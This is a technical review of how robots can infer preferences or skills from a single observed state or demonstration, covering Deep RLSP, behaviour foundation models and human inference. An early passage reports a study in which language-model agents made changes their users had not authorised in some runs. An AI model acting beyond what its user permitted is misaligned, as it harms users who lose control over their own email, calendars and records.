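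In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people each arrange six sets of household objects in places such as a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. Methods that used both a person's earlier arrangements and the objects currently in place did better than methods that used only one of the two. Methods that rely on the current scene alone do poorly when it contains few objects.

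When the shelves were identical, people paid more attention to which objects belonged together than to which shelf they were on. One photograph of mugs on the left shelf can't show whether a person wants the mugs on the left or just wants them together. A second photograph, with all the mugs on the right, would rule out the first explanation. Even a consistent arrangement can have several motives. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) distinguishes practicality, habit, keeping related things together, and common sense about where things belong.

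Side effects have also become a practical problem for language models that act through software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes that the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the models made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs.

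In one kind of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email, and the model also comments on a linked internal ticket. The researchers specified in advance which changes each request permitted, so they didn't have to infer the user's preferences from the state of the office. That state would often be poor evidence, because a ticket may have no comments either because the user wants it left alone or because nobody has got round to it yet.

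## Recovering a movement skill from one state of a simulated robot

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) has to calculate over every state, which is possible in a small gridworld but not with a moving robot. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* describes a common test robot, a flat, two-legged runner in the physics simulator MuJoCo. An action sets the torques at six joints. The robot's state consists of 17 numbers, eight for its height and angles and nine for velocities. Even if the learner divided each number into only ten levels, there would be 10^17 states.

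Deep RLSP, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2021, samples a few likely pasts instead of adding up all of them. It still uses a linear reward, θᵀf(s), and adjusts θ to make the observed state s_0 more probable. In the robot experiments, the learner received a single state from a robot that was, for example, running or balancing, and had to learn to do the same. The learner could use the policy it inferred because it had the same body as the expert, whereas a household robot couldn't use Alice's policy.

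### Simulating backwards

An ordinary simulation uses the policy to pick an action, then the dynamics to find the next state. Deep RLSP reverses this with two neural networks. The *inverse policy*, π⁻¹(a_t | s_{t+1}), predicts which action the expert took just before a given state. The *inverse dynamics*, P⁻¹(s_t | a_t, s_{t+1}), predict the state in which the expert took that action. The learner can go back any number of steps by alternating between the two.

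Suppose Alice is on square 5 of a corridor, and her policy is to step right 90% of the time and left otherwise. If she was equally likely to have been on square 4 or square 6, the inverse policy should give a 90% probability that she has just stepped right. If she did, the inverse dynamics give square 4 as her previous position. If her policy had been to step left 90% of the time, she would probably have come from square 6. The likely past depends on the policy, so the learner has to retrain the inverse policy whenever it changes its guess about the reward, using transitions it collects by running its current policy.

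The learner trains the inverse dynamics on a separate dataset, which usually comes from a robot acting at random. Using random behaviour works if only one earlier state could have led to s_{t+1} through the action a_t. Otherwise, Bayes' rule gives

P⁻¹(s | a, s′) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) p(s, a)

and p(s, a), the frequency with which the robot takes a in s, depends on its policy. This can matter when a foot hits the ground, since a fast landing and a slow one may leave the robot in nearly the same state.

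Simulating forwards is easier because the learner already has the simulator and doesn't need to learn the forward dynamics. It trains its policy by trial and error on the current reward, using soft actor-critic. Soft actor-critic also rewards randomness in the robot's choices, much as the softened Q in RLSP does.

### Comparing two sets of paths

In each round, the learner trains a policy for the current weights and retrains the inverse policy. It then simulates T steps backwards from s_0. From the earliest states it reaches, it runs the current policy forwards for T steps. Finally, it changes the weights by the difference in total features:

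θ ← θ + α(f_backward − f_forward)

where α sets the size of the change. The update raises the reward for features that are more common in the inferred past than in the current policy's behaviour.

This rule follows from the exact gradient if the dynamics are deterministic. In RLSP, each step of a past contributes

g_t = f(s_t) + E[F_{t+1}(s′)] − F_t(s_t)

where F is the total of the features that the agent can expect from then on. With deterministic dynamics, the expected value in the middle is just F_{t+1}(s_{t+1}), which cancels with the last term of the next step. Adding up all the steps leaves

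f(s_-T) + … + f(s_0) − F_-T(s_-T)

The terms before the minus sign are the features along the backward path, and the last term is the features the current policy would collect from the same starting point.

For example, suppose the only feature is forward speed, and the observed cheetah robot is running at 5 metres per second. It chooses a new action every twentieth of a second, so its speed one step earlier was probably similar whatever it did. A backward path of four states might therefore have speeds of 5, 5, 5 and 5. Suppose an untrained policy starts from the earliest of these states and stumbles, with speeds of 5, 4, 3 and 2. The difference between the two totals is 20 − 14 = 6, so the weight on speed rises and the next policy is rewarded more for running. If the policy later runs faster than the observed robot, the difference becomes negative and the weight falls.

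The velocities in s_0 matter because without them, a snapshot of the cheetah in mid-stride might fit a robot running forwards, running backwards or falling over. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the velocities make the task a little easier than it sounds. Repeating the experiments with the velocities hidden would show how much they help.

### Keeping the simulated past plausible

Errors in the inverse networks accumulate as the simulation goes further back. If each backward step has a 5% chance of producing an impossible posture, 64% of paths will contain at least one after 20 steps. Deep RLSP therefore starts with a short horizon and gradually lengthens it. At first, the current policy may never visit states like s_0, so the inverse policy has little training data for those states. As the inferred reward improves, the policy should visit them more often and provide better data for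 longer simulations.

The simulator can also correct the backward paths. The learner can start the simulator in a predicted earlier state, apply the predicted action, and check where it leads. This keeps the paths closer to the laws of motion, but it doesn't show whether the expert was likely to have followed them.

The learner also needs features, and the ones that matter for balancing on one leg are hard to list by hand. The learner can't get them from s_0 either, because a network trained to make s_0 more probable could produce a feature that picks out only that state.

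Deep RLSP instead learns its features before using s_0. It trains a *variational autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress each state into a short list of numbers, f(s), and reconstruct the state from that list. This prevents the features from fitting s_0 specifically, but makes them depend on what the dataset contains. A robot acting at random rarely runs or balances for long, so the features may represent running and balancing states poorly.

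The pendulum task, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, was an exception to the use of random data because random pushes soon knock the pole over. Its training data included runs by the expert, so the learner had more information from the expert than the single observed state.

### How well the robots moved

Lindner and colleagues took the observed states from expert policies that they had trained on the true rewards with soft actor-critic. These experts were therefore close to the kind of agent that Deep RLSP assumes, which a person wouldn't be. The table gives the average return (the total true reward in a run) over three repetitions of the training with different random seeds. The standard error is in brackets.

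| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP, 1 state | 10 states | 50 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 (299) | 335 (328) | 339 (331) |
| Cheetah, forward | 13,236 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,917 (421) | 6,078 (589) |
| Cheetah, backward | 13,361 | 5,730 (2,733) | 7,917 (249) | 7,588 (171) |
| Hopper, penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 (634) | 2,998 (62) | 1,667 (737) |
| Hopper, run ends on falling | 3,274 | 68 (8) | 47 (21) | 72 (1) |

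With one state, the cheetah earned 35% of the expert's return when running forward and 43% when running backward. In the Farama Foundation's current version of the environment, the forward reward at each step is the speed in metres per second, minus a torque cost of at most 0.6, and a run has 1,000 steps. The learner clearly learned to run, but by that formula its forward return of 4,591 means an average speed of about 5 metres per second, compared with over 13 for the expert.

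The pendulum's average is misleading. According to the Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum*, the agent gets one point for each step until the pole tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), up to a maximum of 1,000. Scores can't be negative, so three runs can average 303 with a standard error of 299 only if one scored about 900 and the other two failed almost immediately. The averages with 10 or 50 states also imply one success and two failures, so Deep RLSP could learn to balance the pole, but more states didn't make it more reliable.

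The hopper is a one-legged robot. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* describes a reward of one point per step for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a tiny amount for torque. A hopper that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about 1,000, so a return of 1,850 in the version with a penalty suggests that the robot was also moving forward. In the version where a fall ends the run, 68 points means that the hopper fell within about 70 steps, or roughly half a second, unless it was moving backwards.

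The failure is probably related to the constant that inverse reinforcement learning can't determine. Adding the same number to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged only if the agent can't affect how long the run lasts. Suppose the inferred reward averages −1 per step. A hopper that falls after 20 steps gets −20, while one that hops for 1,000 steps gets −1,000, so falling as soon as possible maximizes the total reward. If a fall doesn't end the run, the robot can't avoid the remaining negative rewards by falling.

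Increasing the number of observed states from 1 to 10 raised the average return on both cheetah tasks and made the results much less variable. Increasing it from 10 to 50 did not raise the average return further. With only three seeds, the differences between 10 and 50 states could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the learner needed more than 10.

Lindner and colleagues also tested *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which trains a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and rewards the learner for behaviour that the network misclassifies as the expert's. GAIL had one advantage in the comparison because it received transitions instead of isolated states.

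With one transition, GAIL scored a perfect 1,000 on the pendulum, about 990 in both versions of the hopper task, and slightly below zero on the cheetah tasks. Even with 50 transitions, it averaged no more than about 2,100 on either cheetah task. GAIL did best where staying upright earns most or all of the points, and its hopper score is about what a robot would get for standing still. A common form of GAIL never gives a negative reward, which encourages the learner to keep a run going regardless of what it has learned about the expert. This could explain the pendulum score.

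### Rewarding similarity to the observed state

The most awkward comparison for Deep RLSP is with a method that simulates no past at all. AverageFeatures, the simpler method from the gridworld tests, uses the features of the observed state as the reward weights. With one state, the reward is

r(s) = f(s_0)ᵀf(s)

apart from its scale. The learner then trains a policy on this reward in the usual way.

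| Task, with 1 state | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 303 (299) | 6 (2) |
| Cheetah, forward | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) |
| Cheetah, backward | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) |
| Hopper, penalty for falling | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) |
| Hopper, run ends on falling | 68 (8) | 99 (45) |

AverageFeatures got 93% of the expert's return when running backward, more than twice as much as Deep RLSP. Its average was also higher on the forward task and the penalised hopper, but the standard errors are too large to conclude that it was better there. Simulating the past gave no visible advantage on these tasks.

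The form of the reward helps explain this result. Suppose the features are the 17 numbers in the cheetah's state. If the observed robot was moving forward, the reward increases with forward speed. It also increases with each joint's angular velocity in whichever direction the joint was turning in s_0. But a leg that swings forward soon has to swing back, so joint velocities can't add much reward for long, while forward speed can stay high throughout the run. Since the reward is linear, it keeps increasing past the observed speed, so the best policy runs as fast as it can, which happens to be almost exactly the true task.

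Deep RLSP can lower its weights when the learner moves faster than the robot in the simulated past. This is sensible if the expert preferred a particular speed, but it may limit the learner's speed if the expert was trying to run as fast as possible.

The simpler method can fail on the pendulum. The pendulum's state consists of the cart's position, the pole's angle and their two velocities, all of which are close to zero when the pole is well balanced. Suppose the pole leans 0.01 radians to the right in the observed state s_0. If the features are the four raw numbers, the part of the reward that depends on the angle is 0.01 times the angle. This part is ten times higher at 0.1 radians than at 0.01, so the robot gets more reward by tipping the pole further to the right. If all four numbers in s_0 were exactly zero, every state would get a reward of zero.

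AverageFeatures also failed to learn to balance the cheetah on its front leg. The same problem could explain this, because a reward that increases with the robot's tilt will push it past the point of balance. Deep RLSP simulates a past and compares it with current behaviour, so it can detect that the expert held the position and the learner didn't.

Rewards inferred from a state tend to favour that state. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. When a robot is running, the observed state s_0 includes a high speed, so rewarding the robot for staying in states similar to s_0 rewards it for running.

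In the running results, the observed state mainly indicated that the robot was moving quickly and in which direction. The learner worked out how to coordinate six joints by practising in the simulator, where the reward let it improve on its clumsy first attempts. The results therefore don't show that one state contained a running skill. If the learner had known in advance that the task was to run either forward or backward, it could have identified the direction from the sign of one velocity.

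The argument for simulating the past rests more on the pendulum and the balancing cheetah, where similarity alone failed. The balancing cheetah is the more interesting case because Deep RLSP balanced the pendulum in only one run out of three, after training on data that included the expert.

### Balancing and jumping

To test Deep RLSP on behaviours that are hard to describe with a reward function, Lindner and colleagues used DADS, an algorithm that discovers varied skills without being given a task. One DADS policy balanced the cheetah on its front leg, and another made it jump. The researchers gave Deep RLSP one or more states from each policy and watched videos of what it learned.

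Deep RLSP used one state to learn a recognisable version of balancing on one leg, though the robot wasn't especially steady and its head sometimes touched the ground. There was no true reward for balancing to score the result with, so the researchers relied on their own judgement that it had learned the broad outline of the skill. The result would be stronger if people had rated the videos without knowing which method had produced each one. A simpler check would be to measure how long each policy kept the other leg off the ground.

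Jumping needed about 50 states, probably because a balancing robot looks much the same from one moment to the next, while a jumping robot crouches, pushes off, flies and lands. A single state shows only one of these phases. If the push-off takes up 10% of the jump, a sample of 10 random states has a 35% chance of missing it. With 50 states, the chance is about 0.5%.

In principle, a learner could simulate backwards from a mid-air state to the push-off. But it would have to reconstruct the contact between the foot and the ground, where small errors in the inverse dynamics can produce a very different inferred past. It would also learn little about the landing, which happens after s_0.

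The learner can tell rising from falling without time labels on the 50 states, because the robot's vertical velocity differs between the two even at the same height. Running also has phases, but they all share a high forward speed, which may be why one state was enough to start the cheetah running.

### Work since 2021

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the one-state robot experiments or a direct comparison with a newer method, so the results in the tables still rest on three seeds per task from one research group. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists the last change to the *deep-rlsp* code as May 2021.

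Lindner and colleagues didn't expect their simple way of learning features and inverse models to work in much larger environments or on real robots, but they hoped that progress in learning environment models would help. Such models have since improved, but better predictions of physics wouldn't remove the ambiguity about what the expert wanted.

Other researchers have improved imitation from states without actions, but usually with much more data. *LS-IQ* (2023), for example, includes tests on the cheetah and hopper with 1, 5, 10 or 25 expert trajectories of states only. Even one full run of the cheetah contains about 1,000 states in order, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a newer algorithm would do better than Deep RLSP when given a single state.

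*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the closest later work on simulating backwards, and it concerns goals in small, discrete environments. It calculates how probable an agent's observed state would be for each goal the agent might be heading to. An earlier method simulated whole journeys and discarded those that didn't pass through the observed state, and it needed over 300,000 simulated journeys per goal in a 7-by-7 gridworld.

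Chandra and colleagues instead start at the observed state and trace paths backwards, as graphics software traces light from a camera back to a lamp. Their algorithm picks earlier states that were likely to lead to the current one, then weights each path to correct for that selection. At each step it may stop at random, and it corrects the weights for this too, so that it doesn't follow improbable pasts forever. It also simulates some paths forwards from likely starting points and joins them to the backward ones where they meet. With these changes, 10 samples per goal gave inferences of comparable quality.

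The corrections keep the estimated probability right on average, however the algorithm chooses its backward steps. Deep RLSP averages over the pasts that its inverse networks produce, so systematic errors in them can also distort the reward. But Chandra and colleagues' method needs the probability of moving between any two states, which is easy to calculate in a gridworld and much harder for a robot with continuous positions and velocities. Their method also chooses among a few candidate goals, while Deep RLSP must learn a reward for a whole pattern of movement.

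Another approach is to train an agent on many behaviours before it sees the expert. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) describes agents trained this way that can take a goal state or a single demonstration as a prompt, and *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) uses similar agents for imitation.

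## How earlier training lets one example suffice

One state carries only a few bits about a policy, so a robot that performs well after seeing one state, or even one full demonstration, must get the rest of its information elsewhere. Its designers may have narrowed the problem so that it needs fewer bits. The robot may also have practised in the environment or learned from other tasks before it saw the example. The difference matters because a robot learns from practice what it can do, but not what the expert would have done.

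### Treating the state as a goal

The question is much narrower if the learner only has to reach the observed state. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave simulated agents one observation of a goal state and let them practise without rewards or demonstrations. Their method is a form of *contrastive reinforcement learning*, which uses the agent's own runs to learn which actions tend to lead to which later states.

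The method trains two networks. One turns a state and an action into a vector φ(s, a), and the other turns a possible later state g into a vector ψ(g). Training picks a moment from a stored run and a state that came later in the same run. It then adjusts the networks so that the inner product of the two vectors is higher for this pair than when the same moment is paired with unrelated states. In the ideal case, the result is

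φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) = log Q(s, a, g) − log ρ(g)

Here Q(s, a, g) measures how likely the agent is to visit g after taking a in s, with later visits counting for less, and ρ(g) measures how common g is in the data. Since ρ(g) is the same for every action, the agent can choose actions by their inner products alone. If one action is twice as likely as another to lead to g, its inner product is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69.

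The agent always tries to reach the one hard goal when it collects new data, but it also trains its policy on other goals. When Liu and colleagues trained the policy on the hard goal alone, performance fell.

Liu and colleagues tested contrastive agents on four tasks. In three, a robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block from one bin to another, or insert a peg into a hole. The fourth was a spiral maze. An agent acting at random never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or 400,000 at the maze. The contrastive agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. They eventually solved the arm tasks with all five random seeds. In all four tasks, success rates were considerably higher than when the agent practised on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people. The researchers can't fully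 explain why the method explores so well.

The agents found different ways to reach the same goal. One pushed the block against the side of its bin and flicked it into the other bin. Another picked the block up and dropped it gently, and a third chose between these methods depending on where the block started. If an expert had lifted the block because it was fragile, the goal state wouldn't have shown this, and flicking it would still have counted as a success. The method also assumes the observed state is worth reaching, which isn't true of Bob's messy room.

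### A stock of behaviours learned in advance

These agents needed thousands of attempts to learn each task. A *behaviour foundation model* is trained before anyone specifies a task. It can then turn a reward, a goal or a demonstration into a policy for the same environment, often within seconds.

Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, use a design called the *forward-backward representation*. Each policy in the model's stock has a label z, which is a list of numbers. The model learns two further vectors, F and B, such that

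M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′)ρ(s′)

M is the discounted number of visits to s′ that the agent can expect if it takes a in s and then follows policy z, and ρ(s′) is the share of s′ in the training data. F therefore describes where an action leads in the long run, while B describes a state as a destination. For any reward r, the value of an action is the sum of M × r over all the states the agent might visit:

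Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ Σ ρ(s′)B(s′)r(s′)

The sum on the right doesn't depend on the action, and the model uses it as the label z for that reward. The policy then takes whichever action has the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. If the approximation were exact, this policy would be optimal for r.

For example, in the two-room house, let B be (1, 0) for the study and (0, 1) for the hall. Suppose F is (3, 1) for the red door and (1, 2) for the blue one, ignoring its dependence on z. To reach the study, the agent sets z to (1, 0). The red door then scores 3 and the blue door 1, so the agent takes the red door. To reach the hall, it sets z to (0, 1). The scores are then 1 and 2, so it takes the blue door.

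To imitate an expert, the simplest method rewards each state by how much more common it is in the demonstration than in the training data. The ρ in the sum cancels, leaving the average of B over the n states of the demonstration:

z = (B(s_1) + … + B(s_n)) / n

To reach a goal state g, the model uses z = B(g). If the demonstration consists of a single state s_0, the imitation formula and the goal-reaching formula both give B(s_0). The method therefore produces the same policy whether the aim is to imitate an expert who was once in s_0 or to go to s_0.

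A second version, which Pirotta and colleagues call regularised, has the same problem. If b is B(s_0) and C is the average of BBᵀ over the training data, its label for one state is

z = C(C + bbᵀ)⁻¹b = b / (1 + bᵀC⁻¹b)

This is b divided by a positive number. The division doesn't change the best policy, so the robot again heads for s_0. The paper's other imitation methods can't work from a single state because they need the expert's actions or the states that came next.

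Averaging over a longer demonstration helps to separate what the expert maintained from what was temporary. Suppose B consists of a runner's speed and the angle of one leg. Over a whole run, the speed stays at 5 while the leg swings between 1 and −1, so the average is (5, 0). A single state might give (5, 1), and the reward it implies would also favour keeping the leg forward. This reward measures similarity to the observed state, much as AverageFeatures does, but with learned features.

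This similarity is imprecise. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* describes a "reward blurring" that limits how precisely z can specify a location. Blurring might help a running robot, because some of the reward for one moment of a stride would spread to similar moments, but it would be a problem for a robot inserting a peg into a hole.

### What the stock is worth

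Pirotta and colleagues tested their models on 21 simulated tasks, including mazes, walking and running. They had trained the models on data from an agent exploring each environment without rewards or demonstrations. They then gave the learner one complete demonstration and scored its return as a percentage of the expert's.

| Method | Average score | Time to produce a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning from scratch | 31% | 3 hours 14 minutes |
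| Reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the expert | 70% | 7 hours 3 minutes |
| Behaviour cloning among the model's stock of policies | 68% | 1 minute |
| Averaging B over the demonstration | 69% | Under 5 seconds |

The two versions of behaviour cloning are the most useful comparison, because they follow the same principle and use the same demonstration. Choosing from a stock of sensible policies more than doubled the score, as expected from the theory that choosing among fewer candidates requires less data.

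Another method scored 77% by repeatedly heading for the state ten steps ahead in the demonstration. Its slight lead disappeared when the learner started from different states than the expert had. It also can't go beyond the end of the demonstration, so if the demonstration is a single state, that state is its only goal.

A test with yoga poses comes closer to learning from one state. The expert held each of ten poses for 100 steps, and the learner had to reproduce the sequence. The forward-backward model scored 49.5, about the same as a model built only for reaching goals (50.8). No policy could get a perfect score, because the demonstration switched instantly between poses.

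### Humanoids prompted with one pose

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) tried single-pose prompts on a simulated humanoid whose state consists of 358 numbers. Their training also favours movements that resemble those in about 29 hours of recorded human motion. Training ran for 30 million steps, or about 11.6 days of simulated movement at 30 steps per second.

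They then gave the model 50 stable poses they had selected by hand. It reached the requested pose 48% of the time, and a larger version did so 66% of the time. Agents trained separately for each pose succeeded 98% of the time, so the general model was much less reliable, but it didn't have to be trained again for each pose.

The separately trained agents tended to reach the poses faster but moved less naturally. When 50 people compared video clips, they found the general model more human-like for 69% of the poses and the separately trained agents more human-like for 6%. The prompt doesn't specify how to reach a pose, so the general model must have learned to move naturally from the motion recordings. Its movements are a good guess at how people in general would reach the pose, but they aren't evidence of how a particular expert did.

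In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They trained the model in simulation with 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long, then prompted the robot with single poses. It settled into natural postures close to the targets. When somebody pulled it to the ground while it was holding a T-pose, it stood up and returned to the pose, although the prompt did not describe getting up.

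The researchers removed the velocities from these target poses, so a robot given a pose from the middle of a run would probably try to hold that pose instead of running.

A familiar pose can also require a new policy if the robot's body changes. With a 4-kilogram weight on its torso, the robot lost its balance within 5 seconds when prompted to stand on one leg. Li and colleagues then searched for a better z, adding a reward for keeping the right foot off the ground, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. The extra reward specified which part of the pose mattered, which the pose alone didn't show.

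### Learning which tasks are likely

Earlier experience can also teach a learner what people tend to want. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) used demonstrations of other tasks to learn a prior over rewards. With this prior, their method could infer the reward for a new task from images and a few demonstrations. This is *meta-learning*, in which a learner uses many tasks to get better at learning the next one.

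In the vase example, seeing the vase intact after a single crossing raised the robot's probability that Alice cares about it only from 1% to 2%. If the robot had already learned from other households that 90% of people care about their vases, the same observation would raise the probability from 90% to about 94%, and nearly all of that confidence would come from the data on other households.

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) describes a method that infers the task from a single demonstration and learns a reward it can separate from the environment's dynamics. This matters if the learner has to act somewhere new, as with the red door and the study.

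*One-shot imitation learning* trains a network without a reward, typically on pairs of demonstrations of the same task. The network learns to use one demonstration as a guide to the behaviour in the other, and after training it can follow a demonstration of a new task. But someone has to know which of the training demonstrations show the same task, which isn't always possible with a large, unsorted collection.

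### Robots that learn from one demonstration

In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a two-armed robot that learns a new task from one video of a person doing it. The robot first estimates how far it has got through the demonstrated task. It then predicts what its own cameras should see next, and works out its actions from that prediction. It learns a new task in 29 seconds on average, without retraining.

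The robot succeeded in 62% of trials on tasks that required skills absent from its training data. That data included 193,462 robot trajectories from 229 tasks, plus 5,847 videos of people. A version trained only on matched human and robot demonstrations, without the first stage of training on robot trajectories alone, performed poorly.

The video still mattered. Models that received only a verbal instruction had trained on the same robot trajectories, but the best of them succeeded about 17% of the time. How the robot used the video also made a large difference. The success rate was 21% when the model received the whole video at once, and 45% when it received only the part that matched the robot's progress. The rate reached 62% when Chen and colleagues also trained the model to predict what would happen next in the video, instead of what the robot would see a fixed time later.

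Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, needed far less robot data because they built more assumptions into their method. They recorded one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks in 17 hours. When the robot gets an instruction, it finds the demonstration with the most similar task description and object. It moves its gripper to the same position relative to the object as in that demonstration, then replays the recorded movement. Pretrained vision models find the object, and another component estimates how the object has moved since the demonstration.

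The robot succeeded 78% of the time on the demonstrated tasks and 68% on 100 tasks with unfamiliar objects. In a smaller comparison, this method did better with three demonstrations per task than behaviour cloning did with 50. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect behaviour cloning to overtake it with enough data, because replaying one recording at a time prevents the robot from combining what it learns from several. Their recordings also include the gripper's position 30 times a second, so they contain much more information than a video without actions, let alone a single state.

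*Any2Act* (2026) tests whether a robot with this much prior knowledge uses the demonstration or ignores it and does what usually works. Across six tasks, with 50 trials per task in each condition, the robot succeeded in 67.3% of trials with the right demonstration but in only 23.7% when the demonstration conflicted with the instruction. On two tasks where the order of steps mattered, the conflicting demonstration caused the robot to abandon the instructed order in most trials. The robot was therefore using the demonstration, even when it should have followed the instruction.

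A learner can copy an example closely without knowing the demonstrator's objective. *ICLR* (2026), a paper on imitation learning with visual reasoning, points out that the same actions can fit different objectives in a cluttered scene. Earlier demonstrations can make one objective more likely, but only if the earlier demonstrators' reasons are a good guide to this demonstrator's.

### Practice in place of earlier demonstrations

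Some systems start with one demonstration and generate the missing data. In *Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models*, Heppert, Nguyen and Valada (2026) move a person's demonstration into a simulator, where a programmed expert repeats the task as often as needed. The robot learns from those repetitions. On three real-world tasks, the average success rate was 26.6% higher than with a recent alternative. Much of the skill comes from the programmed expert, which must be able to perform the task in new arrangements.

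*OneDemo* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt one recorded trajectory to new arrangements of a task. Training on 50 generated trajectories per task raised the average success rate on four two-armed tasks from 28.5% to 48.3%.

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, provide a comparison without a stock of behaviours or demonstrations of other tasks. Their agent receives one recording of an expert's states and then practises. At each stage of training, its reward is proportional to

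φ(s)ᵀ(ψ_E − ψ_π)

where φ(s) gives the features of a state, ψ_E is the discounted total of those features in the expert's recording, and ψ_π is the total that the agent's current policy can expect. If the expert's run contains more forward speed, the agent gets a reward for moving faster. Deep RLSP makes a similar comparison, but has to simulate the expert's past because it has no recording.

On ten simulated walking and running tasks, this method's average return was 16% higher than that of competing methods, some of which also received the expert's actions. But the agent practised for a million steps, as many as the expert had used to learn from the true reward, and it could compare itself with a complete recorded run. If the recording contained only s_0, ψ_E would equal φ(s_0), and the agent would again be trying to match one state.

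### When the true behaviour is unfamiliar

This prior knowledge can mislead a robot when it is asked to do something new. The robot that learned a thousand tasks treats an unfamiliar object as if it were the closest one in its memory. If the right movement lies between two that it has seen, it picks one of them. It can overlook a kettle's spout and approach the kettle from the wrong side, and once it starts replaying a movement, it cannot detect the mistake. Choosing the wrong demonstration accounted for 22.3% of its failures on familiar tasks.

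Humanoid models have a similar tendency. When Li and colleagues requested an impossible pose, the robot adopted a similar, natural one. This is sensible if the request contains an error, but not if someone wants an unusual pose that the robot could achieve. Tirinzoni and colleagues found that their model performed poorly on movements very different from those in its motion recordings, such as movements on the ground.

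Pirotta and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect foundation model may perform worse than the expert even with unlimited demonstrations. In Bayesian terms, a behaviour with a prior probability of zero still has zero probability after any amount of evidence.

A learner can also be very confident in the wrong answer. Suppose a 12-metre wall has doors at 1, 6 and 11 metres, and the learner assumes that Alice is equally likely to be heading for each. It expects her to stop near her chosen door, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5 metres. Instead, she walks to a window at 8 metres. Her position is about 22,000 times as likely if she was heading for the middle door as if she was heading for the one at 11 metres, so the learner is over 99.99% sure that she wanted the middle door.

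But if she had wanted the middle door, she would have stopped at least 2 metres away from it only about once in 16,000 visits. The learner doesn't account for how unlikely this is because it only compares the doors with each other. If it had given a 1% prior probability to Alice stopping anywhere along the wall for some other reason, that explanation would now have a probability of about 90%. The learner still couldn't infer that she wanted to look out of the window.

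HOST can store its videos and reuse them, but it requests a new one if no stored instruction and scene are similar enough to the current ones. Chen and colleagues warn that this check for unfamiliar tasks may become less reliable as the collection grows and the differences between tasks become more subtle. The check also wouldn't detect that a particular person wants a familiar task in a familiar room done differently.

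## How people infer intentions from a still scene

People bring a lot of prior knowledge to a still scene, much of it about other people. If they find a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a phone on an empty reception desk, they may guess that the receptionist was restless, had little to do and will be back soon. Lopez-Brau and colleagues give this example. To find out how precise such inferences are, they limited the evidence to a single pile of cookie crumbs.

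### Crumbs on the floor

Each scene was a floor plan of a 7-by-7-square room with up to three doors, a goal in each of three corners, and sometimes a few walls. Someone had walked from a door to a goal and dropped crumbs on the way. Participants judged which door the person had used and which goal the person was trying to reach.

The researchers compared these judgements with a model that considers every door d and goal g:

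p(d, g | s) ∝ p(d, g) × Σ p(s | τ) p(τ | d, g)

Here s is the scene, and the sum is over all paths τ. The last term, p(τ | d, g), describes how people walk. Each step carries a penalty of 1, reaching the goal brings a reward, and the walker is Boltzmann-rational with a high β. Equally short routes are therefore about equally likely, while a step in the wrong direction is hundreds of thousands of times less likely than one in the right direction. The other term, p(s | τ), is 1 divided by the number of steps in τ if the crumbs lie on that path, and zero otherwise. All doors and goals have equal prior probability. Lopez-Brau and colleagues fixed these settings before they collected any data.

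In the first experiment, 40 people judged 23 scenes, using a slider for each door and goal. Their average judgements correlated with the model's at 0.94 (0.95 for goals and 0.92 for doors). The model also matched their uncertainty. When the crumbs fitted two goals equally well, people divided their confidence between those goals.

To test whether people were simply picking the goal nearest the crumbs, the researchers trained a second model on surface cues, which were the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the goals and doors. Its predictions correlated with people's judgements at only 0.49. But this was a fairly weak comparison, because the model learned from only 22 scenes at a time and its training data showed only which goal people favoured in each, not how strongly. The instructions also helped the main model, because participants had learned that every door was equally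 likely and that the person went straight to one goal, which are two of that model's assumptions.

In the second experiment, 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. These paths were about 17,000 times as probable under the model as under a random walk, but that isn't strong evidence for the model, since a random walk seldom goes straight anywhere. A better test is agreement with the first experiment, and the share of drawn paths that used each door and goal correlated at 0.89 with the earlier group's slider judgements. Lopez-Brau and colleagues conclude that people draw paths in proportion to their probability instead of always choosing the most likely one. However, each person drew only one path per scene, so the spread could also come from people disagreeing about which path was most likely.

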